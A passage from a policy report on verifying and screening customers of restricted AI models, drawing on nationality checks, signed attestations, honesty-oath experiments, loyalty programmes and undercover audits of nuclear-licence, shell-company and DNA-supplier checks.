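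Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Suppliers usually hold several facts about a customer that seem related to citizenship, but none of them establishes whether the person is foreign under the export rules.

| Information | What it shows | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Billing country | Where the customer's bank or card is | A French student in Boston can have an American card |
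| Internet address | Where the connection appears to start | Americans travel, and anyone can route traffic through another country |
| Home address | Where the person lives | A citizen and a visa holder can share a flat |
| Driving licence | Who the person is | It usually doesn't state citizenship |
| Foreign passport | One citizenship | The holder may also have a green card or a US passport |
| Company account | Who pays | It doesn't reveal the employees' citizenship |

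The passport and selfie checks described in the previous section would have only partly helped. An American passport proves that its holder may use the model. But an American who verified with a driving licence would need another document, and a permanent resident would need a green card as well as a passport.

Business customers are harder to screen because their own administrators add users, and a software company that builds a product on Claude may have thousands of customers with whom Anthropic has no direct contact. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls for establishing users' nationality. An American employer may already hold immigration papers for its staff, but it would have to match those papers to logins and pass the results on.

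Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so even a nationality check with a small error rate would have missed many foreign users. If 100 million users were foreign and the check recognised 99% of them, a million would still get through. The order allowed no exceptions, so the only way to comply that evening was to cut off everyone.

### How well nationality picks out misusers

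Suppose Anthropic barred foreign users and could establish every user's citizenship perfectly. The detection rate would be the share of misusers who are foreign, and the false positive rate would be the share of legitimate users who are foreign. If those shares were the same, barring foreigners would be no better than barring people at random.

There seem to be no published figures on misuse by nationality, so this example uses invented numbers. Of a million users, 100 intend misuse. Foreign nationals make up 70% of the legitimate users and 90% of the misusers. Citizens of one hostile country make up 1% of the legitimate users and 30% of the misusers.

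| Who is barred | Misusers barred | Legitimate users barred | Misusers per 100,000 barred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All foreign nationals | 90 | 699,930 | 13 |
| One country's nationals | 30 | 9,999 | 299 |

If people were barred at random, 10 of every 100,000 barred would be misusers, so the broad rule hardly improves on chance. Even if every misuser were foreign, only 14 of every 100,000 people barred under the broad rule would be misusers. The narrow rule picks out misusers far better, but it misses 70 of the 100 misusers and bars more than 300 innocent people for each one it stops.

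Both rows also assume that misusers apply under their real nationality, which the fraudulent accounts and stolen logins described earlier would hide.

### The arguments for and against

One argument for the government is that American police can arrest someone who misuses AI in Ohio but can do little about someone who does so in Moscow. This limit on jurisdiction is a good reason to consider where users are, but a weaker reason to consider their citizenship, because a Brazilian student in Ohio is as easy to arrest as her American neighbour while she is in the country.

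Foreign governments can also put pressure on their citizens. Anthropic made this argument about companies in 2025, and it extends to individuals, since a state can threaten an engineer's parents or promise him a career. The argument supports caution about nationals of a few states, particularly staff who handle model weights, but it doesn't explain why the order covered Canadians. A rule broader than a list of countries might prevent evasion through third countries, such as chip smugglers' use of Malaysia. But neither rule stops a foreign agency from using an American's account, which is the simplest way around both.

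Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as an emergency measure, in which officials stop the transfer first and settle the technical dispute later. That is sensible if the danger is grave and the facts are unclear, but it is an argument for a short suspension, which doesn't need to depend on nationality. This one did, so it affected American security teams only because Anthropic couldn't comply in any other way.

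Opponents point out that a foreign intelligence service can recruit citizens. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent mentioned in the first section, was an American. Recruitment takes time and exposes the recruiter, so a nationality rule might still deter some attackers. But recruiting someone to provide an AI account is probably much easier and less risky than recruiting someone to pass on state secrets, because the recruit only has to lend a login and may never learn what it was for.

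R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This seems wrong for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since Anthropic shut off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening. The difficulty is knowing who is using the model.

The best documented objection is that the rule harms allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the cut-off showed allied users they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, and that it strengthened the case in Europe for building its own. Other countries may turn to Chinese open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme already has, and nobody vets the users of those models. Rozenshtein notes that controls on a laboratory's foreign staff could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

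Licences and exemptions can reduce this harm. The exemption of 26 June let foreign engineers use Mythos 5, but only if the government had approved their employer. But the first organisations to regain access were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit its international Glasswing partners.

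## Signed attestations and loyalty pledges

Suppliers often ask applicants to sign a statement about what they plan to do, because passports and shareholder registers don't show this. These attestations take almost no effort to collect or to sign falsely. How much protection they give depends on what happens to people who sign falsely and on how many applicants would withdraw rather than lie.

### Promises, facts and allegiance

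Suppliers and governments ask for different kinds of statement, and some are much easier to prove false than others. The wording in this table is invented.

| Statement | Example | Can the supplier check it at sign-up? | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about use | "We will test only systems whose owners have agreed" | No, because it concerns the future | Usage logs, or an investigation after an attack |
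| Fact about affiliation | "No company based in China owns most of this firm" | Often, from registers and public records | A record of the tie at the time of signing |
| Loyalty pledge | "I bear true allegiance to the United States" | No | Hardly anything short of treason or a confession |

A false statement about affiliation is false when the applicant signs it, but a firm that promises to test only its own systems and attacks someone else's a year later may have meant the promise at the time. A prosecutor trying to show that the firm lied would have to prove what it intended when it signed. A supplier closing the account for breach of contract only has to show what the firm did, which is much easier.

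A loyalty pledge is an attestation of allegiance to a state, cause or institution. An AI supplier would learn very little from one, because allegiance is only loosely related to misuse. A patriotic American can run a ransomware gang, and a harmless French researcher might refuse to swear allegiance to the United States.

The attestations described in earlier sections cover use, security and affiliation, and none includes a pledge of loyalty. Governments have asked people for such pledges many times, and the practice is older than any promise about AI.

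### What a signature can do

Signing an attestation can create legal liability, and in the United States a false one carries more legal risk when it is made to the federal government than to a private company. Knowingly making a material false statement to the federal government, such as on a Commerce Department form, is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. Lying to a private company, such as on a supplier's sign-up page, is not automatically a crime, though the company may sue for breach of contract and prosecutors may be able to charge fraud.

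A signed attestation can also work as a moral reminder. According to one psychological theory, people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and a declaration made beforehand makes cheating harder to excuse. The reminder can only affect someone who wants to be honest.

Some applicants exclude themselves when they see what they must sign. A security firm that planned to resell its access may read the ban on reselling and decide not to apply. Honest applicants who object to being asked to sign may also drop out.

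Finally, the signature records what the applicant claimed and when, which helps with later enforcement and makes it hard for the applicant to plead ignorance of the rule. If the logs later show that the claim was false, the supplier can end the contract without arguing over what the customer understood. This works even if the customer felt no guilt and did not fear being taken to court, but it requires someone to read the logs, and the customer will already have had access by then.

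### When a false signature pays

Economists often analyse crime as a gamble, following a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. Suppose that someone would gain *B* by signing falsely, and that the lie adds a penalty *F* with probability *q*. Someone who cares only about the expected gain signs falsely when

*B* > *qF*.

Suppose a consultant wants to use a restricted model to break into a competitor's client database, which is worth $40,000 to him. To get access, he must sign a false attestation, which would cost him $300,000 in damages, legal fees and lost business if it were discovered. At a 5% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is only $15,000, so he signs. He would refuse only if the chance rose above about 13%, or if the penalty rose above $800,000 at the same 5% chance.

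The penalty in this calculation includes only what the signature adds. Breaking into a database is already a serious crime, and someone willing to risk prison for it may not worry much about an extra charge. But a false form can be easier to prove than the attack, so the signature may raise *q* more than *F*.

The gain from lying also depends on the consultant's next-best option. If he could earn $30,000 of the $40,000 with an open-weight model, lying to the supplier gains him only $10,000. This is less than the expected penalty of $15,000, so he doesn't sign and uses the weaker open-weight model instead.

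If he instead lives in a country that tolerates attacks on foreigners and doesn't extradite its citizens, his chance of punishment might be one in 10,000, which makes the expected penalty $30. A harsher law wouldn't help, because the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter him at those odds. The supplier can still close his account, but if a replacement costs $200, even a certain ban costs him only $200.

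A false attestation can be hard to punish when the signer is a front company with no assets, even one based in the US. Intelligence officers are even harder to deter, because lying on forms is part of their job and their government protects them.

Signatures therefore deter people who have names, careers and property that a court can reach. They also depend on identity checks, because a supplier can't raise *q* much above zero without knowing who signed.

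Most people are not as calculating as the consultant. If *M* is the amount of money someone would give up to avoid telling a lie, the condition becomes

*B* > *qF* + *M*.

Psychologists who study honesty oaths are in effect trying to increase *M*.

### Experiments with honesty oaths

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers chose 20 of the oaths from 98 suggestions by 44 experts and added a plain one for comparison: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study." *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025).

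Participants played an online tax game in which they sorted numbers into odd and even under a time limit, earned a penny for each second left over, and then reported their income. The researchers deducted 35% of the reported income and gave it to the Red Cross. Nobody punished underreporting, so a participant who earned 50p and reported nothing kept an extra 17.5p. A control group of 953 people saw no oath. Everyone else saw one of 21 oaths and could commit to it by ticking a box or retyping the text.

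| | No oath | Plain oath | Best oath |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average share of income reported | 82.3% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Participants who underreported | 31.3% | 27.5% | 18.5% |
| Participants who reported nothing | 9.4% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Tax lost | 21.9% | 18.1% | 11.6% |

Across all 21 oaths, the average share of income reported was 3.9 percentage points higher than in the control group, a small effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Ten of the oaths still outperformed no oath after a correction for multiple comparisons, with gains of 4.5 to 8.5 points. Chance usually inflates the largest of 21 results, and when Zickfeld and colleagues adjusted for this, the top gain fell from 8.5 points to 7.4.

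The most effective oath named the exact behaviour required, which was honest reporting of "my final income from the sorting task". An oath stating that the study forbade misreporting did nearly as well, while appeals to trust or good character did little. But none of the 20 special oaths was reliably better than the plain one after the same correction, so the evidence that wording matters is weaker than the evidence that oaths have an effect. Ticking a box worked about as well as retyping the oath.

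Other experiments mostly agree that the effect is real and modest. A meta-analysis of 124 earlier results, cited by Zickfeld and colleagues, found an average standardised effect of 0.27, which fell to as little as 0.14 after corrections for journals' preference for positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an effect of 0.13 across a series of experiments in several countries, although in one of them the oath made people more dishonest.

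*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* offered some participants the chance to sign a truth-telling oath before a game in which they could send false messages for gain. Dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, even on a lenient one-sided test. The oath had much more effect on lies that hurt the other player than on lies that benefited both.

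These experiments provide little evidence on self-exclusion. In the tax game, 444 people, about 2% of those who saw an oath, did not commit to it, and they could keep playing anyway. Refusals were most common for the two longest oaths, which suggests that many of these people were avoiding the typing.

### Where people sign

A famous 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and three colleagues, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, claimed that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The paper reported two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. In the field experiment, it reported that customers who signed at the top declared about 2,400 more miles of driving, which would normally raise their premiums. Governments in several countries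 put effort into applying the idea.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes six studies, with 5,794 participants in total, that failed to confirm that people are more honest when they sign before reporting information rather than after. All five of the original authors took part. The sixth study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, who reported their own puzzle scores and travel expenses and were paid based on what they reported. The original experiment had found a very large reduction in cheating, of 1.05 standard deviations, but the repeat found a reduction of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

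Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data. Before the experiment began, cars in one group had driven about 15,000 miles more on average than cars in the other, which should almost never happen if the insurer had assigned customers at random. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, later published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. *PNAS* retracted the paper in a notice that Mazar (2023) dates to 13 September 2021.

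The retraction does not settle whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues compared two positions for a signature and expressly made no claim about that question. The tax-game study does address it. Mazar and Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted paper, also contributed to the tax-game study, but they were two of about 40 collaborators, Zickfeld handled the data, and the team has made the data public.

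### From small lies to determined attackers

The average participant in the tax game earned 49p, so could gain at most about 17p by lying. Nobody faced a penalty, yet 69% of the control group reported honestly, so *M* was worth more than 17p to most people. An oath that raises *M* slightly can change the behaviour of people who were close to indifferent, but a criminal who expects $40,000 is far from indifferent.

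Average honesty is also the wrong measure of an oath when very few applicants intend serious misuse. Suppose that 100 of a million applicants do, and that many of the others would occasionally break minor rules. An oath could make the others noticeably more honest without stopping any of the 100, and it would still look successful in an experiment on ordinary people. Even with the best oath, nearly one participant in 20 reported no income, and the people AI suppliers worry about are rarer and more determined than those participants.

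The timing also differs. Participants who saw an oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, compared with 85.0% for those who saw it before the sorting task. If a delay of a few minutes matters even slightly, an attestation signed months before any misuse probably has little moral influence by then.

The findings are more relevant to customers who are careless or tempted, such as an employee who might lend a login to a friend. A specific statement made just before the action seems more likely to work on them than a general promise at sign-up. For example, a supplier could ask a tester to confirm, before each simulated attack, that the system's owner has approved it in writing. To test this, the supplier could show the question to a random half of its testers and compare how many in each half later turn out to have lacked permission.

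### Loyalty oaths and loyalty investigations

In 1778 the Continental Congress required civil and military officers to take a loyalty oath. General Benedict Arnold took his at Valley Forge on 30 May, swearing to defend the United States against King George III (National Archives, *Benedict Arnold's Oath of Allegiance*). Two years later he tried to hand the fort at West Point to the British. The oath came to be seen as a failure because the traitors of the time had sworn it (Rackow, 1961, *The Federal Loyalty Program*), though nobody can say how many waverers it kept loyal.

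President Truman's programme, created in March 1947, was much larger and did not rely on people's word. His Executive Order 9835, as reproduced by Teaching American History, made each department head responsible for keeping disloyal staff out and told departments to investigate.

According to Rackow, the Civil Service Commission screened applicants and each agency screened its existing staff. If the screening turned up anything derogatory, a full investigation followed with the FBI's help. About 150 loyalty boards heard the cases. Accused employees could bring a lawyer and witnesses and could appeal to a central review board, but they often never learned who had accused them.

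The boards could take into account membership of any organisation that the Attorney General had listed as subversive. Goldstein (2006), in *Prelude to McCarthyism*, shows how weak this evidence could be. The first published list had about 90 names, of which 47 came from a wartime list that the Justice Department had not re-examined. For many of the supposedly fascist groups, officials later found incomplete files or none. An employee's honest answer about membership could therefore reveal nothing about the danger he posed.

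Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reports an early count by Attorney General Tom Clark. The government had cleared 2,110,521 employees and referred 6,344 to the FBI for further investigation. Of those referred, 883 had resigned before a hearing, and 44 only shared a name with a suspect. The boards had decided 1,092 cases and found 59 people disloyal.

From 1947 to 1956, the US government screened more than five million workers, of whom an estimated 2,700 were dismissed and 12,000 resigned, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. These totals include the first years of a stricter programme under President Eisenhower. The screening does not appear to have uncovered any spies. It also cleared at least one man who later became a security case, Joseph Petersen, who worked for a highly secret agency. *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ*, a press article of the time, describes his case.

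A low base rate explains much of this. Goldstein reports that Clark put the number of Communists among roughly two million federal employees at two dozen, and most Communists were not spies. If the first round of screening had flagged 90% of those 24 people and 0.3% of everyone else, about the share that went to the FBI in Clark's count, it would have flagged around 22 Communists and 6,000 others.

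Clark thought numbers were the wrong measure, because even one disloyal person could be a serious threat. This is a reasonable argument for investigating people in sensitive posts, but a less convincing one for investigating everyone regardless of their access, as the order did.

The outcome also depended on the threshold for dismissal. In 1947 a dismissal required "reasonable grounds" to believe someone was disloyal. From 1951 a "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty was enough. Rackow gives the example of John Service, a diplomat who passed four reviews between 1945 and 1949 and then lost his job under the new standard. The Supreme Court later overturned his dismissal on other grounds.

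None of these figures measures the effect of an oath. The dismissals resulted from FBI files, informants and hearings, and a signed pledge alone would not have led to them. The resignations are harder to interpret, because some of the 12,000 people who resigned may have had something to hide and others may have wanted to avoid an ordeal.

### Two tests that relied on the signature

Macmillan's *Red Scare* recounts how many state governments, universities and businesses followed Truman with campaigns of their own, which often included loyalty oaths. In 1949 the University of California told its staff to sign a statement that they were not members of the Communist Party. In August 1950 its governing board dismissed 31 professors who had refused to sign because they objected to a political test for academic work. The board did not accuse them of being Communists. In 1952 California's Supreme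 Court ordered the university to reinstate the professors.

The statement was a poor screening test, because a Communist who was willing to lie could sign it and keep his job, while a professor who was not a party member but refused on principle lost hers. Because the statement concerned a fact, the university could in theory have exposed a false signature later, but the signing requirement by itself identified only the people who refused.

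In the National Defense Education Act of 1958, Congress required anyone who wanted a federal student loan to swear allegiance to the United States. Applicants also had to sign an affidavit that they did not believe in, belong to or support any organisation that taught the violent or illegal overthrow of the government. Hardly anything could disprove an applicant's statement about belief, although a membership list might disprove a denial of membership.

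Harvard, Yale and a number of other universities withdrew from the loan programme or refused to join it in protest, so some of their students lost access to loans regardless of their politics. A revolutionary who needed money for tuition could have signed both the affidavit and the oath of allegiance. Congress repealed the affidavit in 1962 but kept the oath.

### Certifying foreign ties in research

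American research agencies now ask researchers whether they belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of these programs from key roles on federally funded research. The programs, typically run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, recruit researchers on improper terms, such as requiring them to hide the arrangement or hand over intellectual property.

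Each key researcher on a grant certifies in the proposal, and every year afterwards, that they don't take part in such a programme. Their university or institute certifies that it has told them about the rule and that they have complied. Unlike allegiance, a recruitment deal usually leaves evidence, such as a contract, a salary or a laboratory abroad.

The best-known penalties for hidden foreign ties arose from older disclosure requirements, and institutions paid several of the large ones. The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan paid $5.5 million in 2019 over Chinese grants to two of its researchers. Stanford University paid $1.9 million in 2023 over foreign support for 12 faculty members, and the Cleveland Clinic paid $7.6 million in 2024 over undisclosed support for one employee. All three payments were settlements with the Justice Department, which don't establish that the institutions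 broke the law.

Some researchers have also been penalised. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, received a $50,000 fine and six months of house arrest for tax offences and false statements about his part in a Chinese talent programme. Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, received 37 months in prison and an order to repay about $3.8 million. Officers had arrested him in Alaska as he prepared to board a flight to China. If he had left a day earlier, he might have faced little punishment for his false statements.

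This is why the employer's signature is valuable. A university has an endowment, wants more grants and can't flee the country, so *qF* is large for the university even when it is small for the researcher. That gives the university a reason to check what its staff tell it. Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover up to three times its losses from anyone who obtained federal money with a false claim.

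An AI supplier that copied the arrangement would have weaker penalties to threaten. That law protects public money, so a customer who lied to get a commercial account would normally face only a ban and a claim for breach of contract. The supplier would also have to detect the lie. In the research cases, investigators did so by comparing people's disclosures with other evidence, such as foreign grants and employment contracts.

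## Undercover tests of organisational checks in other fields

Suppliers can count the applicants they refuse, but they usually can't tell how many misusers they have admitted. Undercover testers avoid this problem by inventing the applicants, so they know how many should have been refused. If a supplier accepts 15 of 20 false companies, its detection rate for companies of that kind is about 25%. Estimates of chip smuggling can't provide such a rate because they leave out the front companies that sellers turned away.

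The figure applies only to applicants like the invented ones, and real criminals may prepare more or less carefully. Testers with official permission don't risk prison, so they can't measure how many people a check deters. They also can't learn how often it wrongly rejects honest applicants unless they send in some of those too.

### A licence by post

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies that use radioactive material, for example in medical devices and construction gauges. Most states issue these licences themselves under agreements with the NRC. The main security worry is a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. An international scale ranks quantities of radioactive material by danger. Category 3 begins at the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone who handles it, category 2 at ten times that amount and category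 1 at a thousand times.

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, tested the licensing system by incorporating two companies that did no business. They applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the name of one and to a state regulator in the name of the other, asking to buy machines of a type used on building sites. They found everything they needed for the Commission's form on its website, except the training for a radiation safety officer.

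A Commission examiner telephoned nine days after the investigators posted the form, explained what to correct, and asked the company to certify that it would return the machines to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the certification. The Commission approved the application four days after their last correction, and the licence arrived by post about four weeks after they had applied.

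The Commission's guidance listed 12 screening criteria. For instance, examiners could search for the company online or ask the state whether it was registered, but they could skip these steps if nothing seemed suspicious. The registration check would not have helped here, because the investigators had registered the company.

The state examiner told the investigators that she would inspect their office and storage before granting a licence. They had neither, so they withdrew the application. The prospect of an inspection was enough to stop them, though a better-funded applicant could have rented a building.

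The investigators removed the quantity limit from the Commission's licence and faxed the altered version to two suppliers. Both offered to sell them machines, and one offered twice as many as they had requested, with a bulk discount. A representative of one supplier said that his company compared each order with the maximum on the customer's licence but did not check the licence with the Commission, so the check relied on a number that the customer could have changed. Together, the two suppliers offered enough material to reach category 3.

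The Commission suspended this kind of licensing after GAO told it about the test in June 2007, and issued extra screening guidance within two weeks. NRC (2007) promised that the agency would visit every new applicant or require the applicant to come in and prove its good faith. It also argued that the danger was small, comparing the radiation from such a bomb with that from a CAT scan of the chest and stomach.

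According to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008), an independent panel blamed the Commission's openness, because the investigators had learned from published guidance every step the Commission would take with their application. The panel recommended reviewing what was public. But secrecy was probably a less important remedy than visits, since the neighbouring state's visits were a long-standing policy and still stopped the investigators.

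### Officials visit an empty building

For the next test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the investigators invented three companies and rented a vacant unit in an industrial or office park for each. Each company applied for a source just below the category 2 threshold. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* dates the three applications to the first half of 2015. By then, the Commission's guidance required officials to visit every unknown applicant and to stop presuming good faith. The investigators did nothing to make the units look like businesses, because they wanted to see whether a visiting official would notice.

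One regulator asked detailed questions about the company's business and past experience, which the investigators struggled to answer. It also asked for a copy of the company's state business licence, which they didn't have. The day after the visit, officials reported that they could not verify the radiation safety officer's work history, which the investigators had made up. The regulator closed the application.

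Another regulator refused to issue a licence until the site looked like a working business and had a secure storage container. Its officials noticed that the drawings of the building were wrong and asked how the company would move the source to its truck when the unit had no garage door. Applicants can't easily prepare for such questions by reading the guidance, because the questions arise from inspecting the site.

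The remaining application succeeded. It went to a state regulator whose form was longer and more detailed than the others. The regulator's official accepted the company's written and spoken assurances that it would build the facilities, hire qualified staff and set up secure storage after it had the licence. The official handed over the licence at the end of the visit, when the company had done none of these things.

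All three regulators worked under the same national guidance. The Commission's performance reviews would not have predicted which one would grant the licence. That regulator was rated satisfactory in every area at its last review, while one of the two that refused had recently been under heightened oversight, partly because of concerns about its licensing staff's qualifications.

The investigators used the genuine licence to get a signed commitment from one vendor, then altered the licence and got a second vendor to agree. Together, the two sources would have made up a category 2 quantity. A company that openly asked for that much would have faced stricter security requirements.

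White (2016), a health physicist at the Commission, pointed out that GAO had succeeded "in only one case" out of three. But three attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, so the test is better evidence of how a visit can fail than of how often visits do. If the three applications were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such companies that would get a licence would run from about 1% to 91%.

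The test applications were also unusually easy to catch. If the investigators had furnished the units and had an accomplice act as the safety officer's referee, one or both of the refused applications might have been granted a licence.

### Forged papers

In the latest test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one. They sent copies to two vendors, paid the invoices and had category 3 radioactive sources shipped to a shell company. They refused each shipment on delivery, so the material stayed with the shipper or vendor. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that GAO used five shell companies with websites, and that a third order failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent.

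| When | What the investigators did | Attempts | Successes | What stopped the others |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2007 | Applied for a licence without premises | 2 | 1 | A planned visit, after which they withdrew |
| 2015 | Applied for a licence with empty premises | 3 | 1 | Scrutiny during and after a visit |
| 2007 and 2015 | Asked to buy with an altered licence | 3 | 3 | |
| 2020–2022 | Ordered with a forged licence | 3 | 2 | Someone recognised the forgery |

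Altered and forged licences worked in five of six attempts, although in the first three of these GAO stopped once it had an offer to sell. The vendors did not break the rules by not calling the regulator. A vendor must confirm the licence with the regulator or through the Commission's online system for category 1 and 2 quantities, but may rely on the customer's copy for category 3. GAO noted in 2016 that the Commission had not updated the rules on this since 1978.

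A telephone call would have exposed the forged licences, and the altered ones too if the vendor had asked about the quantity. In 2022 Commission officials told GAO that they could order vendors to start calling immediately but did not see a sufficient basis for doing so. Instead, they proposed to change the rules, which they expected to take until at least the end of 2023.

The Commission did not make the change. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the commissioners split 2–2 on the draft rule in March 2024, with one of the five seats vacant, and that staff then had no plans to pursue it. The Commission had updated its guidance and checklists for site visits in 2019. In May 2025 GAO still listed the check on category 3 licences as a priority. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) found that the Commission had carried out none of the priority recommendations since then.

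The Commission and GAO disagree partly about what to count as harm. When the Commission sets security rules, it considers deaths and injuries caused directly by radiation, and a category 3 source would be unlikely to cause many. GAO also counts evacuation, cleanup and lost business. It cites estimates by Sandia National Laboratories that a single dirty bomb would cost $24 billion to $30 billion. An accidental leak of less than a category 3 quantity at a Seattle medical centre in 2019 cost $156 million.

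The Commission's staff concluded in 2017 that the risk didn't justify the cost of tracking category 3 sources and licences centrally. GAO puts the cost at about $27 million over ten years and objects that the staff never estimated the benefits. At the lower damage figure, tracking would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one such attack during the decade by about 0.11 percentage points. Whether it would is a matter of judgement, because a terrorist could also steal a source. The Commission maintains that its rules already keep the material safe.

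### Shopping for a shell company

GAO's investigators tested a handful of regulators and vendors, while three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. These firms can sell shell companies, which exist legally but have no business of their own. Zimmerman notes in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that shell companies are often legitimate, but that criminals depend on the secrecy of those with untraceable owners. International standards therefore require the firms to identify their customers.

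*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, draws on more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. The researchers and their assistants wrote as 21 invented people, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some of these people were low-risk customers, and others gave the firms reason to suspect money laundering, corruption or terrorist financing.

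In *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) randomly sent each firm one of six versions of the email, which varied details such as the money on offer. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a related study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also assigned emails at random. Some mentioned international law, penalties or proper conduct, while others contained a neutral placebo. If firms that read about penalties respond differently on average from firms that received the placebo, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the mention of penalties must have caused it. GAO's tests can't isolate a cause in this way, because its three companies in 2015 dealt with different officials and forms.

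In the most often quoted result, nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and more than a fifth asked for no identity documents at all. Firms replied less often to riskier customers, especially those with apparent links to terrorism. But the firms that did reply did not reliably demand better documents when there were warning signs. This is discouraging for any scheme that, like most know-your-customer rules, asks suppliers to look harder at customers who seem dangerous.

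Non-replies make failure rates harder to interpret. Suppose that researchers email 100 firms, 50 reply and 24 of those don't ask for proper identification. The failure rate is 48% of replies but only 24% of emails. Some of the 50 firms that didn't reply may have suspected a crime and deleted the email, and others may never have read it. The researchers were also only soliciting offers, so a firm that didn't ask for proper identification by email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

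Allred and colleagues found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries. A journalist from the American broadcaster NPR got a similar result in a small test in 2012. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* recounts that a firm in Belize, a tax haven, followed the customer-identification rule, while one in Delaware supplied a shell company without asking questions. A certificate of incorporation from a respectable country may therefore reveal little about who owns the company, although a reviewer might instinctively trust it more than one from Belize.

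The project also produced a way to test whether new rules work. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results of repeated experiments with a record of how each country's regulations changed. A regulator that only reads firms' written policies could easily mistake a change in the rules for a change in what firms do.

### DNA suppliers

Like AI developers, companies that make DNA to order sell a product with both medical and harmful uses. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics on record.

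This sample is much larger than GAO's, and the failure rate, about 95%, is much higher. But that rate doesn't measure customer checks alone. A supplier could stop such an order by recognising the sequence or by questioning the buyer, and one that missed the sequence would have had little reason to ask questions. Suppliers can also fairly object that a shipment isn't necessarily a mistake, because legitimate laboratories study the 1918 virus, a single fragment can't infect anyone, and the law did not forbid the sale. To tell a bad check from a reasonable sale, a tester would have to compare these orders with the same orders from an established influenza laboratory.

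American policy on DNA orders has relied mostly on the government's power as a customer. Under a White House framework from April 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy from suppliers that attested that they screened both orders and customers. Those attestations have the weakness described in the previous section unless somebody tests them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also called for suppliers to share data that would help them spot fraudulent or malicious customers.

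### Where the checks broke down

In the nuclear tests, officials and vendors mistakenly accepted the applicant's own account of things they could have inspected or asked about. The Commission's examiner accepted a certification about an office that didn't exist, and a state official accepted promises about equipment during a visit to an empty room. The second mistake is more worrying because the procedure was sound and the official followed it as far as making the visit. An organisation that audits its checks by counting completed visits would have recorded this visit as a success.

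Several vendors relied on a document without checking with its supposed issuer. Calling the issuer takes little effort, but the vendor has to find the telephone number independently, because the number on a forged document may lead to someone working with the forger.

Suppliers that decide separately also give a dishonest applicant many chances. If each of ten suppliers independently refuses 80% of false applicants, a false applicant who tries all ten has about an 89% chance of being accepted by at least one. The shell-company researchers sent an average of about 350 emails for each invented identity. If the firms had shared records of their refusals, they would probably have noticed the same identities applying repeatedly.

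Pooling could let one supplier's mistake shut an honest applicant out everywhere, and antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, as Egan and Heim warned about cloud providers. A shared list would also need to identify people rather than company names, because an applicant can easily return under a new name, and GAO used five shell companies in its last test.

### Applying the results to AI

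Like the vendors in GAO's tests, chip sellers cannot easily recover what they have delivered. The nuclear results are therefore a reasonable warning to anyone who ships chips on the basis of a signed end-use statement.

The nuclear tests are a looser comparison for rented compute and restricted models, because the supplier can still cut a customer off after admitting it. In those tests, wrongly admitting an applicant was almost the same as failing outright. An AI developer that admits a front company but cuts it off a day later, after noticing suspicious requests, has failed at the first check and partly recovered. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly the customer can get what it wants.

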